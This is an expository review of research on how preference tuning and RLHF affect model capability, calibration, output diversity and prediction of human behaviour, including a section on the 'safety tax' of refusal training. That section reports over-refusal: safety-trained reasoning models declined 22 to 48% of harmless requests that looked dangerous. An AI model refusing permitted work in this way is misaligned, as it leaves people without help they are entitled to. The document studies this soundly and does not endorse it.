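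Munjal and colleagues also used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models but chain-of-thought decoding for the base models. Chain-of-thought decoding starts each attempt with a different likely first token and then always takes the most probable next one. This guarantees some variety at the start, whereas a tuned model using random sampling might begin every attempt the same way. Munjal and colleagues wanted to see how base models perform with a stronger sampling method, and left testing it on tuned models for later work.

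The large zero-shot gaps on GSM8K are hard to interpret as lost ability. The tuned Kimi K2 solved 68% of these school problems zero-shot, but it solved 96% with eight examples in the prompt, and 94% of Math-500. Something about the combination of prompt, output and grading must have caused most of the zero-shot failures. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning may change how a model's reasoning has to be elicited.

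Lucky guesses may explain some of the results on MedCalc. Several clinical scores are small whole numbers, and guessing at random among ten of them gives an 88% chance of being right at least once in twenty tries. Kimi K2's base version was 28 points ahead on diagnosis calculations, where such scores are common, but 11 points behind on laboratory calculations.

The choice of grading program also affected the scores. Answers to Math-500 contain mathematical notation, and a program may mark a correct answer wrong because of how the answer is formatted. Under the standard grader, the base version of Qwen3 14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version. Under another program, Math-Verify, the difference was only 0.8 points. For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the program used.

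The small models' gains, 38 points for Llama 3 3B, are too large for any of this to explain. Tuning data often contains a lot of worked mathematics, which would teach a small model skills it hadn't picked up in pretraining. The gains may therefore have nothing to do with human preferences, so they don't establish that small models now get an alignment bonus, which would be the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found. Munjal and colleagues don't claim to know which part of tuning produced the gains.

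There is less evidence on individual stages. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied either SFT or reinforcement learning to the same base model, then tested the results on six general benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. InstructGPT seems to be the exception, as it apparently lost more on SQuAD and DROP through reinforcement learning than through SFT. One possible reason is that the newer experiments mostly rewarded correct answers, while InstructGPT's reward model scored answers on how much labelers would like them, which could change the style of every answer.

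### The safety tax on reasoning models

Some of the largest reported losses come from training models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, five passes of supervised training on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets, one that paired each question with a short, fixed passage of thinking and a direct refusal, and another with long passages of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

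| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe by this measure but lowered its accuracy by 31 points, leaving it less accurate than before it had learned to reason. Plausibly, a thousand examples of the same brief thinking taught the model to stop thinking on every kind of question. But brevity may not be the whole problem, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

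The drop in scores also depended on how well the training data matched the model. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, a DeepSeek reasoning model lost only one point, or two of the 198 questions, after training on the reasoned refusals. Those refusals came from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjecture that data resembling a model's own output does less harm. They also note that this model became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

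This experiment used neither human comparisons nor a reward model, so it measures the performance lost through a crude kind of SFT. The training data also contained no ordinary questions that might have kept the model reasoning. DeepSeek itself trained R1 with a further stage of reinforcement learning aimed at improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

Losses are usually much smaller with more careful methods. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

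safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

where "before" refers to a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training, rather than to a base model. They averaged scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. A 7B reasoning model started at 65.5. Six other ways of making it safer cost it between 1.6 and 5.6 points, and their own method, which adjusts safety updates that would harm reasoning, cost 0.7. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained with their method scored half a point higher than before, while one competing method cost 9 points.

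A loss of 0.7 points is very little. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single wrong answer on it lowers the average by almost that much. The formula also counts any gain as a tax of zero, so averaging the tax over many models would give a positive average even if random gains and losses cancelled out.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, an important drawback that reasoning tests miss because mathematics problems give a model no reason to refuse. Sun and colleagues measured how often models declined harmless requests that looked dangerous. A reasoning model with no added safety training refused about 5% of them on average. After training with their method, it refused 48%, or 22% when they added data meant to discourage needless refusals. The model's reasoning score hardly changed.

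People often treat all these losses as the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "safety tax" and "alignment tax" interchangeably, and defines them as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The results for larger Anthropic models and for GPT-4 contradict this if it applies to preference training as a whole. Equating the terms could also lead a reader to blame RLHF for the 31-point drop reported in *Safety Tax*, but that drop came from supervised training on canned refusals.

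### Making the comparison fair

No prompt format suits base and tuned models equally well, because base models are trained to continue plain text and tuned models are trained to respond in conversations with special markers. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compared the two by having them continue a series of numbers rather than answer structured questions, because base models don't reliably follow chat formats or produce structured output. That is fairer to the base models, but it is not how most people use an assistant.

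Evaluators can instead give each model the format and sampling settings that suit it best, as Bai and colleagues did with sampling in their coding test. The comparison then measures what each model can do with good prompting. Zero-shot scores in a fixed format are still informative, but they depend on both subject knowledge and recognizing what kind of response is expected. For instance, a base model may continue a question with more questions and get no credit, even if it would answer correctly with a better prompt.

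Refusals can also lower a score without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model could still answer 90% of medical questions correctly after preference training, but declines one in ten at random. Its score falls to 81%. That figure is relevant to someone choosing an assistant, but researchers who want to know whether training has destroyed knowledge need the 90%, which they can estimate by counting refusals separately or by making the model pick an option.

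Training on the tested skill can hide a loss from preference training. If a tuning recipe adds eight points through mathematics exercises and takes away three through preference training, the finished model scores five points higher than the base model. Training on the tested skill may also happen before tuning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI mixed training problems from GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark into GPT-4's training data.

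Munjal and colleagues also tested models on versions of Math-500 problems that other researchers had altered so that memorised solution methods would fail. The tuned Kimi K2's score fell from 94% on the original problems to 76%, and the tuned Llama 3 70B's fell from 60% to 22%. These drops suggest that some of the models' success on the original test came from familiar patterns. They don't show that tuning was responsible, because the altered problems may be harder and pretraining could also have taught the patterns.

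To isolate the effect of preference training, we would need to test the same model immediately before and after that stage. Outsiders often can't do this. *Is Capability a Liability?* attributes its results to "post-training" in general, because Meta does not release the intermediate versions of its models.

Small differences also need error bars, but studies rarely report them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 popular benchmarks no longer separated the best models well. GSM8K is close to that point for large models. Kimi K2's two-point loss on it is about 28 of 1,319 problems, which is probably more than chance but small enough that a different prompt or grader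 could reverse it.

### Could the tax be negative?

Some people argue that the alignment tax is negative, meaning that alignment makes models more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, uses RLHF as its main example. RLHF made the outputs of leading models less toxic and dangerous, and it also made the models much better at conversation and at the tasks people gave them. All the major developers adopted it, and the post suggests they did so to stay competitive rather than out of fear of catastrophe. It describes GPT-4 as far more aligned and far more useful than its base model, whereas an alignment tax would have made it less useful.

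The post also cites o1, which it says was better at multi-step problems and four times better at resisting a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It argues that there may be many more techniques that improve both capabilities and safety, and that the best possible one would improve capabilities so much that every developer would have to use it.

One reader replied that RLHF combines a preference for helpful answers with a preference for harmless ones, and that the first may account for all the gains. If developers asked raters to consider only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less. On this view, training for harmlessness still has a downside, but the gains from training for helpfulness hide it. The post's writers answered that refusals are a minor part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

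Bai and colleagues' results support the idea that preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. A reward model trained only on comparisons about harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people would find more helpful, and vice versa. Larger reward models handled a mixture of both kinds of comparison better.

A more basic objection is that usefulness and ability are different quantities, so a model can gain one while losing the other. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of a user's problems but produces unrelated text instead of a usable reply half the time. The user gets a solution 40% of the time. After tuning, the model can solve only 75% of the problems but always gives a usable reply, so the user gets a solution 75% of the time. The model is nearly twice as useful, although its ability has fallen by five percentage points.

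The early experiments fit this description reasonably well, since some or most of the improvement in each case came from making existing abilities easier to reach. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability that labelers were rewarding. A prompt also improved Anthropic's base code model slightly more than RLHF did. GPT-4 is much easier to use than its base model, even though the two had nearly the same average score on OpenAI's exams.

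Ouyang and colleagues worried that people would have an incentive to use less aligned models. Usefulness is still a better guide to that incentive than benchmark scores. Few customers will choose a base model that reads passages slightly better but won't follow their instructions. RLHF has therefore largely removed the incentive for ordinary users, whether or not some ability was lost. The incentive could remain for specialists who know how to prompt a base model, or who have the resources to generate many answers and check them automatically.

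Another commenter on the post distinguished alignment work's average effect on a model's usefulness from the extra difficulty of making an extremely powerful AI safe rather than dangerous. The work can make models more useful on average even if that extra difficulty remains large. RLHF could improve every chatbot and still not be enough to make much more capable systems safe, and the post acknowledges that it probably won't scale to them.

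## What happens to calibration and variety?

Preference training often makes a model overconfident and its answers more alike, even when its test scores hardly change. Both effects follow from a difference between next-token loss and a reward for a single answer.

Next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, whereas average reward is highest when the best answer gets all the probability. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model rewarded only for being right does best by always writing A. Its probabilities then no longer indicate how often A is right, and B never appears.

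### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it gets about 80% of questions right when its confidence is 80%. To check this, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and plot a calibration curve, which shows the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it.

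Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the curve into a single number. *SupportCal* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width and defines it as

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, then answers 40 more with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

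A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which training on a calibration loss alone brought ECE close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains the best-known comparison of a model before and after tuning. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average exam score, so the model probably knew about as much as before, but its probabilities had become a worse guide to when it was right.

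An error of 0.074 is still fairly small, and other tuned models have done much worse. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, the answers GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while those GPT-3.5 gave with about the same confidence were right only 55% of the time. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) also found overconfidence in various tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models.

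### Confidence in a meaning

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests because a single token, such as "B", is the whole answer. On open-ended questions, the probability of a particular wording is a poor measure of confidence, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, often using another language model. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's prediction is Paris, with 70% confidence.

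The study included more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

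Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on tokens might produce calibrated meanings:

1. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its average loss on those questions by about 0.02 nats by moving probability away from every wording of its favourite answer.
2. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
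3. Pretraining probably doesn't miss improvements that are easy to learn, so a base model should be close to calibrated wherever the adjustment is easy.
4. The adjustment is easy if the model can tell, before writing the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. It does not need to know which answer is right.

Only the second step has a full proof, but the experiments support the whole argument. The researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers. Where that distribution was easy to learn, the model was also better calibrated.

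The argument requires a loss that rewards predicting true frequencies, as cross-entropy does. SFT also uses cross-entropy, but RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers do not. Results from three versions of Mistral 7B fit the prediction. The base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one model family, but it suggests that the type of objective harms calibration, rather than tuning in general. A reward for correct answers has the same weakness, even when no human raters are involved.

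Base models are not always well calibrated. They were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer to a school-level problem was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. This also fits the theory, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer before doing so.

### Does the information survive?

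Overconfidence does little lasting harm if a simple correction can remove it. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer is most probable. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113. Further training designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. The model's miscalibration was therefore repairable, but it was not just uniform overconfidence.

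A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores have lost information about which answers are likely to be wrong. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. With a correction fitted to known answers, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on any benchmark. But a correction based only on the confidence score can't distinguish between two answers that both scored 1.0. It gives both the same lower number, which corrects the average confidence but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

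The confidence a model states in words has a similar problem. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on a dataset of humorously edited headlines. A correction that maps stated confidence to a chance of being right cut the calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, fell only from 0.337 to 0.235. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the model's stated confidence contained very little information about which answers were right. However, judging humour is subjective, and the test had no base model for comparison, so tuning may not be the cause.

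A better test is whether a model is less certain when it is wrong, because rescaling cannot change the result. Cox, Xu and colleagues (*Mapping from Meaning*, 2025) ran this test on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. They sampled 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from two datasets and measured how much the answers varied. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer came with more variation than a right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For half of the rows, they spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question.

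| Questions | Wordings × answers | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 × 12 | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA | 6 × 2 | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 1 × 12 | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions | 6 × 2 | 77.9% | 73.1% |

When questions were asked in only one wording, the chat model's answers revealed less about its mistakes than the base model's answers did about its own. Paraphrasing the questions barely helped with the base model, but it closed about half of this gap for the chat model. Cox and colleagues conclude that tuning may make a model overfit to the exact words of a question. The chat model evidently still contained some of the missing information, but several prompts were needed to bring it out.

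The sampling may have exaggerated the gap. Cox and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely. A tuned model that already puts most of its probability on one answer may then give that answer all 12 times, whether it is right or wrong. The model's actual probabilities might have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the 12 samples did.

Developers can also use the base model's confidence to correct the tuned model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* describes a way to do this without questions whose answers are known, though it requires access to both models.

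### What RLHF does to variety

When confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning, overconfidence and lack of variety are closely related. A model that gives the same answer 50 times out of 50 has 100% confidence, and it is overconfident unless it is always right. But many requests have no single right answer, and for those, variety is useful in itself.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF versions of the original 7B LLaMA model. They sampled 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and, by one measure, in meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference.

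RLHF even made summaries of *different* posts somewhat more alike, which suggests the model had learned a house style. The reward model can't be the only cause, because variety across posts was at least as high as with SFT alone when the same reward model was used to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model.

RLHF had clear benefits too. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in its training data. In a separate test of instruction following, the RLHF model did much better on unfamiliar requests that had several steps. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, and suspect it is partly unavoidable and partly a fault of current methods.

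The experiment compares RLHF with SFT, so it doesn't measure the total loss of variety since pretraining. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured over single tokens or whole outputs. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF reduced variety relative to SFT only in summarisation. They found no meaningful difference for instruction following, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts.

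When the researchers increased the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became even less varied, although in theory a larger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The exact optimum of the RLHF objective therefore can't fully describe what happens in training.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. At the closed-form optimum, a small β gives nearly all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, even if its lead is slight. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay as they were under the reference model, so a correct answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than another remains so.

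If one answer is rarer than another but has a higher reward, the two are equally likely at exactly one value of β. The rarer answer is more likely below that value and less likely above it.

In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference probabilities of about 0.017 and 0.0026. According to the formula, the two answers balance at β = 0.132. In the experiment, the policy's preference switched from the first answer to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer who wants both answers would have to set β almost exactly to the balancing value, and with thousands of good answers, no single β would balance them all.

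They propose changing the rewards instead, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). A developer chooses a threshold for what counts as a good answer and picks one good answer z, usually the one most likely under the reference, as an anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log[reference(z)/reference(y)]

Rarer good answers get larger bonuses. Substituting this reward into the formula for the target cancels reference(y), so all good answers end up with the same probability. For example, if two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.22, which is just enough to make up for being nine times less likely.

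GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced a nearly even mix. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model and tested it on creative prompts:

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
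|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. MARA scored better than both algorithms on quality and on the number of distinct answers, although the figures in the last column have standard errors of about 0.25. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so the experiment supports the claim that MARA does no harm more than the claim that it fixes a severe collapse. MARA was no better than GRPO on a measure of how much answers differ in meaning. In a drug-discovery task, it found about 4% more good molecules than the usual method, but their range of structures was not clearly wider.

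The test with 1 and 2 also raises a difficulty for the explanation. Since the two numbers earn equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's odds between them, so a model that began with a moderate preference for 1 should still produce some 2s. Most runs settled on 1, which fits the theory if the starting preference was very strong. But the rest of the collapsed runs settled on 2, which the target cannot explain. Chance differences early in training probably reinforced themselves, because neither the reward nor a weak penalty did much to correct them.

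### Preference collapse

Disagreement among people creates a further problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A about 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores the minority's preference.

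With β = 1, the policy in this example would write A 60% of the time, but only if the reference gives both answers equal probability. If the reference gives A a probability of only 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes it 14% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the usual penalty with one that rewards randomness and doesn't involve the reference. The optimal policy's probabilities are then proportional to exp(reward), which reproduces the raters' 60–40 split.

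Whether a model *should* reproduce the split depends on its use. Someone who wants one answer and has average tastes is best served by A. A company whose assistant answers millions of people may not want to give them all the majority's choice.

### When the model cannot reach the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a different account of collapse for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the ideal target becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed and all its correct answers kept in their original proportions. A weak penalty therefore shouldn't reduce variety among correct answers, but training with such rewards often does.

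Dymetman's explanation is that a real model may be unable to represent this target. It would have to adjust its probabilities at every token so that it produced only correct answers, in the right proportions. Memorising one correct answer is far easier and earns the same reward. When β is small enough, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the memorised answer over a varied policy that sometimes makes mistakes.

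In a small example, a model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. But the model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
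| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The ideal target has an entropy of about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the policy repeats the same token three times, which leaves three possible sequences. At β = 0.1, it almost always produces just one of these three sequences. Other policies of the same limited kind come much closer to the ideal target, but at least one of them is right only 39% of the time. A model this limited can't be both accurate and varied, and a small β favours accuracy.

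How far this applies to large language models is uncertain. They can look back at everything they have written, so they are far more flexible than the toy model, and Dymetman calls the conclusion a qualitative prediction rather than "a formal guarantee". But flexibility may not prevent collapse. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the target exactly, training still collapsed at small values of β.

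This account also helps with a dispute about reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes lost variety to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise argues for other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the choice matters little for a model flexible enough to match its target, but this objection does not apply to a model that cannot reach its target. For such a model, minimising forward KL from the ideal target would do much more than minimising reverse KL to keep correct answers from disappearing.

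Dymetman warns that two experiments with the same β can put very different amounts of pressure on their models. Suppose a developer wants 90% of answers to be correct. The value of β that gives this at the optimum is 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### Is the lost variety worth having?

A model can also lose variety because it stops writing bad answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. They sampled five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. They measured similarity as the share of distinct words that two answers to the same question have in common.

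| Model | Questions | Helpfulness | Similarity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Controversial | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Base with example answers | Controversial | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Chat | Controversial | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Base | Open-ended | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base with example answers | Open-ended | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Chat | Open-ended | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

By this measure, the chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's. But when a base answer to an open-ended question contained information that the chat answer lacked, the base answer was usually poor. The chat model also combined points that the base model had spread over several answers. On controversial questions, the base model mostly argued for either yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides.

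Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers a range of reasonable views. Overton pluralism is probably more useful to someone who asks a question once, because under distributional pluralism they would see only one view, chosen at random.

The middle rows of the table are a rough control for quality. Showing the base model a few example answers, without changing its weights, gave it most of the chat model's helpfulness and made its answers more similar. Better answers therefore seem to be more similar even without preference training. The chat model's answers were more similar still, but they were also better and about twice as long. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

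Some kinds of variety cannot fit into one answer. A model can present both sides of an argument in one reply, but it can't usefully merge ten short stories, or choose both 1 and 2 when asked for one number. Li and colleagues also found anchor spans, which are passages that separate answers share word for word. Removing bad answers doesn't fully explain this repetition.

The fairest tests count only the variety among good answers. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, of which three work, and a tuned model writes nine working programs that use five different approaches. The base model's output is more varied, but the tuned model provides more working alternatives. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models followed this pattern. They varied less in wording and sentence structure but produced more variety of meaning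 among outputs that were good enough, because they wrote more good outputs, not because those outputs differed more from each other.

Tests that give a model many attempts at a problem also don't penalise bad answers, since one success is enough. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers frequently improves success on the first attempt but lowers it over many attempts, and Dymetman cites cases where the trained model does worse than its base model. Such training can make a model worse at finding rare solutions to hard problems, even though it writes more good answers overall.

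## Do preference-tuned models predict human behaviour less well?

Preference-tuned models are worse than base models at predicting what people do in games with several rounds, and probably at predicting how they answer surveys. They seem better at predicting some simpler choices, such as which of two lotteries people prefer.

Predicting what people do is a different task from writing responses they approve of. Suppose someone has $100 to split with you and offers you $20, and neither of you gets anything if you refuse. An assistant might sensibly advise you to take the money. But many people reject such offers as unfair, so a good predictor should give refusal a substantial probability.

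People often want the same model to give good advice and to predict what other people will do. An assistant that helps with a negotiation has to suggest good offers and anticipate how the other side will respond. Social scientists also use language models as stand-ins for human subjects, for example to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) point out in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that nearly all of this research uses tuned models.

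### Ten thousand decisions

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. The models came from 23 families and had up to 72 billion parameters. The tuned versions had typically gone through SFT and then RLHF or DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. In bargaining, players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value each round. In persuasion, a seller promotes a product for 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to trust the pitch. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. In the repeated matrix games, two players play ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Every opponent was a language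 model or a strategy derived from one, though the participants did not know this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then read the probabilities of the possible decisions from its next-token distribution:

p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")]

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.45 and "reject" 0.15, its prediction is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Each model's score was the correlation between these predictions and people's actual choices, coded as 1 or 0. The model with the higher score counted as the better predictor.

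| Game | Human decisions | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. Some gaps were very large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's choices and the tuned version had −0.36, so the tuned model tended to predict acceptance where people refused. Gaps in the matrix games were usually much smaller, with a median of about 0.11 even among the largest models.

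The prompt format doesn't explain the result. In the main test, base models received plain text and tuned models received the chat template, the special markers they had learned to respond to. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had never trained on.

Shapira and colleagues also tested ten versions of the wording for bargaining and negotiation, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One version included an explicit instruction to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 to 3 on it. The tuned models are therefore unlikely to have lost simply by treating a prediction task as a request for advice.

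### Where tuned models did better

The result reversed in simpler settings. On 2,416 one-shot games, in which two players each choose once between two options, tuned models predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 comparisons. They also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a choice between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

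Tuned models even did better at the start of the longer games, before there was any history:

| Game | Round one (base–tuned wins) | Later rounds (base–tuned wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Only the round-one lead in bargaining is statistically significant, but the change after round one is large in all three games.

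### A bias towards how people ought to act

Shapira and colleagues attribute these results to a "normative bias", which makes a model predict how people ought to act instead of how they do act. Raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so preference training shifts probability towards such behaviour and away from bluffing and retaliation. This makes predictions more accurate when people mostly follow the norm, as they may in a simple one-off choice, but less accurate in longer games, where people punish opponents, build reputations and react to what has happened.

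The formula for the change in loss on human text, log Z − E_human[r]/β, shows how the same training could either improve or worsen prediction. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to accepting and rejecting an offer, the reward, based on raters' approval, is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, and β is 1. The optimal tuned model then gives accepting a probability of 0.73. If people accept 80% of the time, the loss falls by 0.18 nats. If they accept only 30% of the time, it rises by 0.32 nats.

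Some direct evidence supports this account. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. A general loss of ability also can't explain why tuned models predicted people's behaviour better in some settings.

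But "normative" here covers both what game theory prescribes and what people approve of. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, whereas raters would presumably approve of cooperation. A bias towards approved behaviour should therefore move a model away from the equilibrium, yet tuned models won on this game by 57 to 14. Shapira and colleagues suggest that one-shot games are so common in training text that tuning may reinforce textbook answers. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation from a preference for fairness.

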